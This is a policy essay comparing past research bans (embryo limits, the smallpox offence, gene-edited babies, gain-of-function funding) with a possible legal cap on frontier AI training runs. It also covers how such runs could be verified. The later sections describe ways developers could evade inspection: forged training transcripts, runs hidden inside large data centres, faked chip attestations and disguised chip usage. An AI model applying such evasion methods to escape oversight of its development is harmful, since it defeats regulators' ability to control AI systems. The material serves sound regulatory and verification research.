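British law has kept a numerical limit on embryo research for decades. In 1984, six years after the first IVF baby was born, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. Researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Until about the time it appears, an embryo can still split into twins, so some people saw its appearance as the beginning of an individual.

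Warnock admitted that the exact number of days in the 14-day limit on human embryo research was arbitrary, though not random. She wanted a rule that people could follow and inspectors could check, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". In *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Devaney (2025) credits the limit with lasting well over three decades while allowing valuable research.

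For most of that time, almost no one could have broken it. Until 2016, scientists could not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. That year, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Once researchers could reach the limit, pressure to extend it grew. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, recommended the extension in late 2024, and it could help researchers understand miscarriage and genetic conditions.

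Another technique avoided the British limit. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's group at Israel's Weizmann Institute grew structures resembling human embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. After eight days in culture, they resembled an embryo of about 14 days. Lawyers generally doubt that such a model is a "live human embryo", so the Act probably doesn't apply. Even if it did, a limit in days would be little use, because a model can skip the early stages. In the Quintavalle case, the House of Lords interpreted the Act broadly enough to cover cloned embryos, but everyone in that case agreed that they were embryos.

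Proposals since then have treated the two problems separately. In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines to require a scientific reason, a defined end point and oversight for all three-dimensional embryo models. The guidelines rule out placing a human model in a womb or growing one to the point where it might survive, but they set no general limit in days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has been reviewing the 14-day limit since early 2025. It asked more than 100 members of the public to consider options for regulation, according to its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026). Its final report is meant to inform changes to the law. In May 2026, when the original limit had been in statute for 36 years, a British bioethicist was still calling for a move to 28 days.

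It is encouraging for AI law that people can respect an arbitrary limit for a long time if they can count it and it has some connection to what worries them. But the fourteenth day of an embryo's development meant the same thing in 2016 as in 1984, while training with 10^25 operations produces a more capable model every year. The embryo models are therefore the closer parallel, because researchers used a new method to get a similar result without crossing the legal line.

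Parliament's alternative test, the primitive streak, would still have worked if an embryo had developed unusually fast. An AI law could similarly forbid further training at 10^25 operations or when the model passes a specified test, whichever came first. Researchers would have to find a test that detects danger as reliably as the streak marks a stage of development, and no such test exists yet.

### Why an imperfect line may still be worth having

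A cap on training computation can delay a dangerous ability even if it can't prevent it forever. The first model to reach a new ability usually comes from a company with a great deal of computation, and later models match it with less. Under a cap, developers have to wait until they can reach the ability with the amount of computation the law allows.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a model with an ability nobody can control would take 10^28 operations with today's methods. Under a cap of 10^25, methods would have to become 1,000 times more efficient before anyone could reach that ability lawfully. That would take about 6.3 years if efficiency tripled each year and 3.9 years if it grew sixfold. Without a cap, companies could start from runs of 5 × 10^26 operations and also make them larger. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued,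 companies would reach the ability in roughly a year at either rate of efficiency growth. The cap would therefore delay the ability by about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster, and by about 20 months even if efficiency grew twentyfold a year.

This calculation assumes that everyone obeys and that 10^28 is roughly right, though nobody knows whether it is. It also leaves out inference and copying from stronger models, both of which would shorten the delay. But researchers who couldn't run large experiments might discover fewer improvements, which would lengthen it. Ending the cap suddenly would be risky, because companies could immediately apply several years of better methods to much larger runs. A legislature would do better to raise the limit in steps.

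Inspectors can still use a threshold that misses some dangerous models to decide where to start, and *Beyond Training* concludes that it remains a "useful pre-screen" at the training stage. But a cap that relied on the threshold alone would fail without warning once somebody found a training method efficient enough to produce a dangerous model below it.

The best evidence would come from an annual test in which an agency pays independent teams to match a fixed set of an earlier frontier model's abilities with as little computation as possible. Only some teams could use the answers of stronger models. Comparing the teams' results would show how much of the reduction in computation depends on copying, and tests with longer inference would show whether the limits on that method persist. The agency would also need companies' records of reinforcement learning, because the public data are too sparse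 to give a reliable trend.

If the unaided teams needed about a third as much computation each year as the year before, a threshold adjusted annually could probably hold for several years. If they needed a twentieth as much, a limit of 10^25 could be obsolete before a new department was fully staffed, and lawmakers would have to rely on capability tests or restrict the research itself.

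## Which controls and penalties have made research bans work?

Governments have enforced narrow bans on research by licensing laboratories, prosecuting scientists and withholding funding. These bans have worked best where scientists needed permission before starting.

### Licensing and inspection in Britain

Nobody in Britain may do research on a human embryo without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has enforced the 14-day limit since 1991. The HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* explains that reviewers first check that the project is lawful, that it needs human embryos and that it needs as many as the applicant requests. Inspectors then visit the site, and a committee makes the decision. The committee considers applications every other month. The HFEA aims to process most applications within four months and charges £500 to £750. It can grant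 licences for up to four years and inspects again before renewing one, according to its *How we regulate*.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* sets a maximum of ten years in prison for activities that no licence could allow, such as growing an embryo past 14 days. The maximum is two years for doing licensable work without a licence, or for knowingly or recklessly giving the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority false information to get one. In England and Wales, only the Director of Public Prosecutions can bring or approve a case, so campaigners cannot privately prosecute scientists without the Director's approval.

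The system has let contested research go ahead fairly quickly. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London applied to edit the genes of human embryos, and the HFEA approved her project the following February. The best evidence that scientists obey the 14-day limit is that a British team stopped just short of it in 2016.

The HFEA has had more trouble with people it suspects of working outside a licence. In January 2007 it searched two London clinics run by the fertility doctor Mohamed Taranissi, and the High Court later found that it had obtained the warrants unlawfully. But when the UK government reviewed the law in the mid-2000s, it kept independent licensing backed by criminal penalties.

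### The American smallpox offence

American law relies on the threat of a long prison sentence to prevent unauthorized work with smallpox. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life, to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use variola, the virus that causes smallpox, except under the Health Secretary's authority. The maximum for unregistered possession had been five years, and the Justice Department had asked Congress for "a much greater deterrent".

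The definition covers any virus that can cause human smallpox and any "derivative" of variola that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence. The second part alarmed researchers because vaccinia, the virus used to make smallpox vaccine, is a close relative of variola. Vaccinia might exceed 85% by one way of comparing genes, and nobody knew whether it had evolved from variola. In December 2006 a federal biosecurity board recommended repealing the offence.

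Congress left the offence in place, and the Justice Department narrowed it in July 2008. The department's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) concluded that "derivative" meant only a virus that people had made from variola. Its lawyers admitted that the broader reading was not unreasonable, and relied partly on the rule that courts resolve such doubts in favour of the accused. They also thought nobody could have *knowingly* possessed a natural descendant of variola, since scientists had not identified one. By then, vaccine researchers had waited more than three and a half years for an official answer about an offence that carried life in prison.

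There seem to have been no prosecutions, but almost nobody could have committed the crime, because only two official repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are supposed to hold variola, the smallpox virus. In July 2014 a government scientist found forgotten vials of variola in a storage room in Maryland, and two of them contained live virus. The offence requires knowledge, so it could hardly apply to vials that everyone had forgotten.

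Variola, the smallpox virus, may also become easier to make. In 2017 David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta revealed that they had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The long American prison sentence would matter more if many people could make variola this way.

### The prosecution of He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV. Chinese rules already forbade this, but the penalties were weak. The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains that ethics guidelines from 2003 banned implanting edited embryos but set no punishment. The rules on fertility treatment allowed a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) for an institution, and no criminal law specifically covered making gene-edited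 babies.

Prosecutors therefore used the offence of illegal medical practice. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), neither He nor his two co-defendants was qualified to work as a doctor. His team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples, and two of the women gave birth to three babies. In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, 100 times the maximum fine under the fertility rules. It sentenced one co-defendant to two years in prison and gave the other a suspended sentence of 18 months.

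He Jiankui also received a lifetime ban from research in the field, China Daily (2020) reported. After his release in 2022, he announced a new laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy, so the ban seems to have left him free to do related research. The ten-year industry ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would need to define the industry more precisely.

A qualified doctor who had done what He Jiankui did might have escaped conviction for illegal medical practice. China closed this gap on 1 March 2021 by making it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* China Daily gives the maximum sentence as seven years. Like Britain's cloning offence, China's offence depends on a physical act that a prosecutor can prove.

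In *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, Li (2026) still expects enforcement problems, because evidence of gene editing is hard to collect and several departments share the oversight. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, rather than an inspector, discovered He Jiankui's plans in a register of clinical trials. He Jiankui then announced the births of the gene-edited babies himself.

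### Refusing public money

Since 1996 Congress has renewed the Dickey–Wicker amendment, a clause in the health department's yearly budget. It bars federal funding for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them. Breaking it isn't a crime, and it doesn't apply to privately funded work. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells with money from the company Geron, in a laboratory separate from his federally funded one.

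Taking stem cells from an embryo destroys it, but the cells can then multiply in a dish for years. In January 1999 the health department's chief lawyer advised that studying the cells did not count as research in which an embryo is destroyed. President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines in 2001, and President Barack Obama removed that limit in 2009.

Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, then sued in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth held that deriving the cells and studying them were parts of the same research, and he ordered the government to stop funding it. An appeals court suspended his order within weeks and overturned it 2–1 in April 2011. The majority found the wording ambiguous, noted its use of the present tense (embryos "are" destroyed), and accepted the government's reading.

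A ban on AI training could lead to the same dispute. Suppose one company unlawfully trains a model above a threshold and another fine-tunes it. Under Lamberth's reasoning, the second company is taking part in the forbidden training, while under the appeals court's reasoning it has started a separate activity. The appeals court's approach would be less secure today, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies when a statute is ambiguous.

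Another budget clause stops private companies as well. Since December 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application for a clinical trial in which researchers give an embryo a heritable genetic change. A company needs the FDA's permission to test an experimental treatment on people, so no such trial can lawfully begin. The clause lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. On 4 June the House passed the 2027 version of the agriculture bill that normally carries it, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026).

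Companies can still do the laboratory work. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is testing its technology on cells and hopes to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Business Standard (2025) reported that another start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million and looked at places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. Two others, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The law may have contributed to the money problems, since investors have less reason to back a product that nobody can sell.

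### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. Such experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, which later exempted ten of them. Officials also asked privately funded scientists to stop but couldn't make them.

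The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review panel for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, partly because funding agencies decided which ones to refer. In 2018 it approved bird-flu experiments like those that had started the dispute.

One project shows how much this system depended on scientists reporting their own results. NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, work with a Wuhan laboratory to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth had to stop and notify the agency if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus became sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. In January 2025, long after the experiments, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

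In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy. The Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* complained that they missed the deadline. The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the policy replaces a system based mainly on lists of pathogens with a test of risk. Research on any biological agent loses funding if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of several outcomes and the result could seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline projects, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal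 Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some people who wanted tighter rules worry that the new rules' wording is too vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. All 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

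Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the new US government policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, welcomes its review of borderline cases because no list can foresee every experiment. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he notes that the policy mostly leaves purely computational work alone. Huxiu reports that the administration needs Congress to pass a law to control privately funded laboratories.

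### What the effective bans had in common

| Ban | Could only a few people break it? | Could scientists get an answer in advance? | Did scientists mostly agree with it? | Did it cover private money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British limits on embryo research | Yes | Yes, by applying for a licence | Yes | Yes |
| US smallpox offence | Yes | Yes, from the Health Secretary | Yes, apart from the definition | Yes |
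| US block on heritable editing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for clinical trials |
| US limit on stem-cell funding | No | Yes, but a judge briefly overrode it | No | No |
| US limits on gain-of-function funding | No | Sometimes | No | Only at institutions that also took federal money |

None of the first three has had a known breach of its central prohibition. The two funding limits changed what the government paid for, but scientists with other funding could continue their work. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, partly in response to the federal limits.

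Like the fields where research bans have worked, frontier AI involves relatively few people, at least for the very largest runs. But no American agency can currently tell a company whether a planned training run is lawful, and an AI licensing authority would have to make decisions quickly. A developer may run hundreds of small experiments while preparing one large run, so the authority would need to license a programme of work, much as the HFEA licenses a project rather than each embryo. It would also struggle to find independent reviewers, because many of the people who understand frontier training work for the companies it would regulate.

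AI researchers agree much less about banning superintelligence than geneticists do about banning edited babies. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that three cell and gene therapy organisations jointly called for a ten-year global ban on heritable editing. Some employees of leading AI laboratories support a ban, but Amodei and many others don't want to stop development. A geneticist who edits a baby can expect to lose colleagues, grants and the chance to publish in journals, while an engineer who leaves for a country that allows larger training runs might gain investors.

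The biggest difference is that the leading AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so withdrawing research grants would mainly hurt universities, which can't afford the largest runs anyway. Federal contracts give the government some influence, but a company could give them up. The FDA clause is a better model, because a permit requirement gives the government control over private companies. Congress would first have to require a licence for large training runs. Even a short budget clause could then stop officials from considering applications for a forbidden kind of run.

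### Who should be liable

A company is the easiest party to hold liable for exceeding a compute threshold, because it owns the records and profits from the model. It could face a fine without proof of intent, since it can count operations during training. But the company may just pay the fine if the model is worth more, so legislators also consider penalties such as closing the company or deleting the model.

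American law already holds some executives responsible for violations they didn't know about. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250. It reasoned that he had the authority to prevent the violation, even though he had delegated that job. The court has been much more reluctant to allow convictions without proof of knowledge when the penalty is a long prison sentence. In 1994 it held that prosecutors had to prove a man knew his rifle could fire automatically to convict him of an offence carrying up to ten years.

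These cases suggest a modest fine for an executive who supervised badly, and prison only for one who acted knowingly or recklessly. Requiring proof of knowledge is reasonable for a compute threshold, because managers plan the size of a training run and can read its logs. Recklessness is a better standard for a capability ban, because managers can only estimate a model's abilities in advance. A knowledge requirement would not necessarily protect a manager who chose to stay ignorant, since American courts can treat him as knowing something if he believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out.

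The Congressional Research Service describes a useful alternative in American law on biological weapons, which makes it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify. The accused must know what they have, but the court judges the justification from the circumstances. An AI offence could likewise require that a manager knew what a training run involved, and let the court decide whether the reasons for it were good enough. This would make it easier to convict someone who sincerely believes a bad excuse, but honest developers would be less certain about what the law allows.

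The British embryo law includes a defence that would also be sensible for engineers under a ban on AI training. Someone who worked without a valid licence can avoid conviction by proving that they acted under another person's direction and reasonably believed that a licence covered the work. This gives junior staff a reason to ask to see the licence before they start, and it would not protect an engineer who knew there wasn't one.

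Cloud providers rent out chips and may know little about what their customers do with them. But a provider can record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so a law could require it to check for a licence before renting out enough for a covered run. A provider that ignored this duty could be fined, and one that knowingly helped with an unlawful run could be prosecuted. Making providers liable for everything their customers train would give them a strong reason to inspect private data or turn small customers away. Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, so a provider's check would not help when Google trains its own models.

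### Whistleblowers and advance rulings

Several foreign scientists knew something about He Jiankui's plans before the public did. According to emails that the Associated Press obtained, He Jiankui told Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, in April 2018 about a pregnancy. Mello objected to the experiment and asked not to be kept informed. It wasn't clear where a foreign scientist should have reported the experiment, and nobody raised the alarm in time.

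A ban on training would help whistleblowers because many existing laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws did not cover many of the risks that worried them, because much of the conduct was legal. Employees also feared losing money. In May 2024 OpenAI admitted that it had threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned, and it dropped the threat.

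California's SB 53 now protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill with broader protection in May 2025, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it.

Rewarding whistleblowers may matter as much as protecting them. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% elsewhere. Dyck, Morse and Zingales thought an important reason was the False Claims Act, which lets a person sue someone who has cheated the government and keep part of the money. Healthcare companies often bill the government, so their employees can use the Act more easily. In the same study, most of the employees who came forward under their own names said they had lost their jobs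 or suffered in other ways.

The new gain-of-function policy uses the same Act. Institutions must certify that they comply, and Mondaq warns that false certifications could expose them to lawsuits. An AI company that takes no federal money would make no claim on the government, so Congress would have to create a separate reward.

Advance rulings can also change behaviour before anyone breaks the law. The health department's 1999 legal opinion made federal funding for stem-cell research possible, and vaccine scientists learned from the 2008 smallpox opinion that their work was legal. American courts are usually reluctant to convict someone who relied on clear advice from the official responsible for the law. But a ruling is reliable only if the facts behind it are accurate, and a company could describe a planned training run misleadingly. An AI agency should therefore protect only companies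 that disclosed all the relevant facts, and publish its reasoning so that others can follow it.

Relying on official advice still carries risk. Scientists had done so for more than a decade when Judge Lamberth's order suddenly stopped their funding. A statute could reduce that risk by protecting anyone who had followed an official ruling up to the day a court overturned it.

### Whether severe penalties deter people or silence them

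Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, and no study seems to have measured how sentence length affects compliance with research bans. The smallpox offence can't settle the question, because there were no known prosecutions and very few people possessed the virus.

There is better evidence that prosecutions can make people afraid to report mistakes. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Federal agents investigated him, and a jury convicted him on 47 of 69 counts, most of them about his research contracts and a few about a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He was sentenced to two years in prison. The heads of two national scientific academies had warned the attorney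 general that the case could discourage other scientists from doing important work on bioterrorism.

In 2010 Beatrice Dias and her colleagues examined research on anthrax and Ebola after Congress tightened the laws on such research in 2001 and 2002. They found no overall drop in published papers, but each paper cost about two to five times as much in research funding. The laws brought in security checks and paperwork as well as criminal penalties, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the extra cost came from fear of prosecution.

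In 2001, Denmark began protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes from most punishment. Filings reportedly rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Flying can't have become that much more dangerous in a year, so controllers must have kept most incidents to themselves before. Engineers at an AI company could easily do the same if they discover halfway through a training run that the model has crossed a legal line.

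A training ban could treat prompt reporting much as the Danish law does. A company that broke the ban by mistake, stopped at once and reported it might lose the model but avoid prosecution. Managers who hid the breach or continued the training run could still go to prison. The law would need to protect an engineer who reported the breach, even if the company's lawyers wanted to wait.

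## Could a forbidden training run be detected?

Promising leniency to companies that report their own breaches won't achieve much if companies that stay silent run no risk of being caught. The chance of detecting a breach depends on what the law forbids, because investigators must establish a different fact for each kind of ban.

| Basis of the ban | What an inspector must establish | Where to look |
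|---|---|---|
| Size | How many operations went into a model | Chips, electricity meters, training logs |
| Method | How the developer scored the model, or what another model did to help build it | Source code, access logs, interviews |
| Purpose | What the people in charge wanted the model for | Messages, plans, advertisements |
| Data | Which files the training software used | Stored data and intermediate copies of the weights |

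Verification means using evidence beyond the developer's word to check that a rule is being kept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides it into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that the training runs a company declares are what it claims, and that there are no undeclared runs in known or hidden data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly separates locating the chips from checking that known chips aren't being used for a large run.

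### Counting chip-days

An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak rate in the number format developers have usually trained with. If training achieves 40% of that rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, each chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^25 operations then takes about 289,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on 10,000 chips or just under three days on 100,000.

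The 40% is realistic, since Meta reported between 38% and 43% when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024. But an inspector who knows only the number of chips and the number of days can't tell whether a run exceeded the limit. At 30% of peak, those 289,000 chip-days yield 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the limit, and at 50% they yield 1.25 × 10^25, which is above it. Lower-precision arithmetic can double the peak rate and widen the range further.

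Chip-day counts are more useful for ruling out a violation than for proving one. Even at full speed in the same number format, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 116,000 chip-days, so anyone who had fewer than that could not have broken the rule. This would let an agency ignore nearly every university and small firm.

To use this arithmetic, an agency needs to know who has the chips. A register could list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Starting one would be feasible because a few companies design and manufacture almost all advanced chips, but keeping it complete would be harder. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of suitable chips and that governments might be unable to find many of them. Companies have sold millions more since. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington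 think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Even the low estimate is enough chips to finish the run above in a month if they were all in one building.

Electricity use is harder to hide. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, and over 29 days they use nearly 10 gigawatt-hours, about what 900 American homes use in a year. A utility would notice a new customer of that size, but not the same run inside a site that already draws 500 megawatts, where it would account for less than 3% of the load. An inspector also can't tell from a monthly meter reading whether the chips were used to train a model or to answer customers' queries.

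Inspectors can count a site's racks, compare serial numbers with the register, and check the cabling for the very fast links that training across thousands of chips needs. They would have to visit often, because 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations between weekly visits. Satellite images help find large buildings with unusual cooling equipment, though Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

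Cloud companies' billing records are probably the cheapest evidence to collect, although they normally don't show the customer's code or data. A customer could rent from several providers, so an agency would have to combine the providers' reports. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers planning training runs above 10^26 operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. The proposal was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked the following January.

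### Repeating parts of a training run

Registers, meters and bills tell an agency who could have done a forbidden run. Shavit's paper from 2023 was an early design for finding out what the chips had actually done, even if a government was trying to hide it. It has five steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
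3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their snapshots. To protect the model, they can work with a hash, a short code computed from the weights that doesn't reveal them.
4. The developer has to match each snapshot to a transcript. A snapshot without a match is evidence of an undeclared run.
5. Inspectors check that the transcript is genuine by repeating parts of it. They start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the data listed next and see whether they arrive at the following copy.

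Once inspectors trust a transcript, they can add up the operations and check other details, such as the share of reinforcement learning or the presence of a forbidden dataset. Shavit thought they could also test whether the finished model exceeds limits on its abilities.

Random sampling works well for large runs. If each chip in an undeclared run still holds a snapshot from it, the chance that inspectors find at least one is as follows:

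| Share of the owner's chips used in the run | Inspectors check 30 chips | Inspectors check 300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

The same arithmetic applies to repeating segments of a transcript. Suppose the developer saved its weights 10,000 times during a run of 10^25 operations, and inspectors repeat 300 of the intervals between saves. That takes 3% of the original computation, or about nine days on 1,000 chips. The inspectors have a 95% chance of repeating at least one false interval if 1% of the intervals are false, but only a 3% chance if a single interval is false.

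The method is also vulnerable to forgery. Two honest repetitions of the same training rarely give exactly the same weights, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round the results differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which a forger can exploit. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the underlying technique, proof-of-learning, in 2021. Rui Zhang and colleagues soon found a way to forge transcripts that passed its checks, and in 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues found forgeries that took less computation. Both groups forged records of training they hadn't done. A company that wanted to evade a cap could use such a transcript to account for chips that were actually being used for something else.

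Engineers have since made progress with the rounding problem. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that should have produced the same answer every time, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote some of the underlying calculations, all 1,000 matched. In one test the new version took 42 seconds, up from 26. The experiment used a model rather than training one, but forgery would be much harder if inspectors could demand exact matches in training.

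Repeating a training run exposes the developer's secrets, because whoever does it needs the weights, data and code. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computer clusters that the developer and the inspectors secure together, which they say still need to be built. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem by proving mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for training an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Each proof took 15 minutes and covered a single adjustment of the weights. A frontier model may have 10,000 times as many parameters, and its developer may adjust them hundreds of thousands of times.

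### Proving which data a developer used

A ban on training with certain pathogen data requires a stricter check than a ban based on size, because even a small dataset can matter a great deal. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method for this in 2023. The developer first fixes the random order in which the model will see the data, so that it can't rearrange the training transcript later. Just after a model has seen a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than it otherwise would, and the effect fades as training continues. Inspectors can therefore test an intermediate copy of the model on the data that the transcript lists for that point in training. If the copy doesn't show this improvement, the developer probably didn't use that data.

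In experiments with small language models, the method caught every attack known at the time from proof-of-learning research. It is much better at confirming that a developer used the listed data than at ruling out the use of other data. A developer who secretly added a small dataset would change few of the intervals, and inspectors who checked only a sample of the transcript would usually miss them.

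Without a transcript of the training run, it is nearly impossible to tell whether a model was trained on most kinds of data. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested methods for telling whether a particular document was in the training data of language models with up to 12 billion parameters. In most cases the methods did barely better than guessing. An agency that seized a finished model would therefore learn little about its training data from the weights alone, although it could test whether the model had a forbidden skill.

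Inspecting training data also puts more confidential information at risk. The data can include medical records or private messages, and an inspector who copied a restricted set of virus sequences would create another copy that someone could steal.

Police don't need this equipment for most purpose-based crimes, since they can look for ordinary evidence of intent. Shavit excluded small-scale training from his design because enforcing rules on it through hardware would require a government to watch what people do on their own computers, which he considered unacceptable.

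### Telling training from ordinary use

A company whose chips were busy all month can claim that they were serving customers, but the chips' power use offers a partial check on this. During pretraining, thousands of chips process a batch of text together, exchange corrections and start again, so their power use tends to rise and fall in step. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while it trained Llama 3. Customers' requests arrive at irregular times, and a small group of chips can handle each one, so serving them is less likely to produce such coordinated swings.

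Researchers at MIT published measurements from thousands of labelled jobs on the university's supercomputer in 2022, and found that software could usually work out what kind of neural network a job involved, but the people who ran those jobs weren't hiding anything. No public test seems to have measured the error rate on a frontier-sized cluster whose operator was trying to mislead inspectors. Power use is also becoming a weaker signal for reasons unrelated to concealment. Sudden swings in demand are bad for the electricity grid, so in 2025 engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described ways to smooth them out.

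Even a good classifier would produce many false alarms. If a company ran 10,000 lawful jobs a month and the classifier misread 1% of them as forbidden training, inspectors would have 100 false alarms to investigate each month. That error rate is acceptable for deciding where to look first, but a prosecutor would need much stronger evidence.

It may be easier to test the company's explanation. If the company says its chips were serving a particular model, inspectors can rerun a sample of the answers on that model and compare the results. Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 as a way to detect providers that secretly substitute a compressed version of a model. With 300 tokens of output, their test distinguished the compressed version from the original almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 out of 1.

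Genuine answers still don't prove that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would have to calculate how much chip time the answers should have taken and compare it with the total, but a company could hide the difference by claiming to run its chips inefficiently. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an unsolved problem. They suggest measuring each cluster's power use with sensors that the operator can't tamper with. Power readings disclose very little about a model, whereas a sample of answers may contain customers' private conversations.

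### Reporting built into chips

In principle, the chips themselves would provide the most accurate evidence of a training run. Many processors already start only software that carries the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia's H100 can also encrypt the work it is doing and issue a signed statement about the software controlling it. A chip designed for verification would also sign a record of its activity, and inspectors could add up these records across a data centre.

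A chip's owner has physical access to it and may want it to report false information. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys that Intel and AMD processors were supposed to protect, and could then fake the signed statements for Nvidia's chips as well. Manufacturers designed these features mainly to protect customers from attacks over a network, but to enforce a training ban, they would have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner.

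Location reporting is closer to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. This would help keep a register accurate, but it wouldn't show what the chip is doing.

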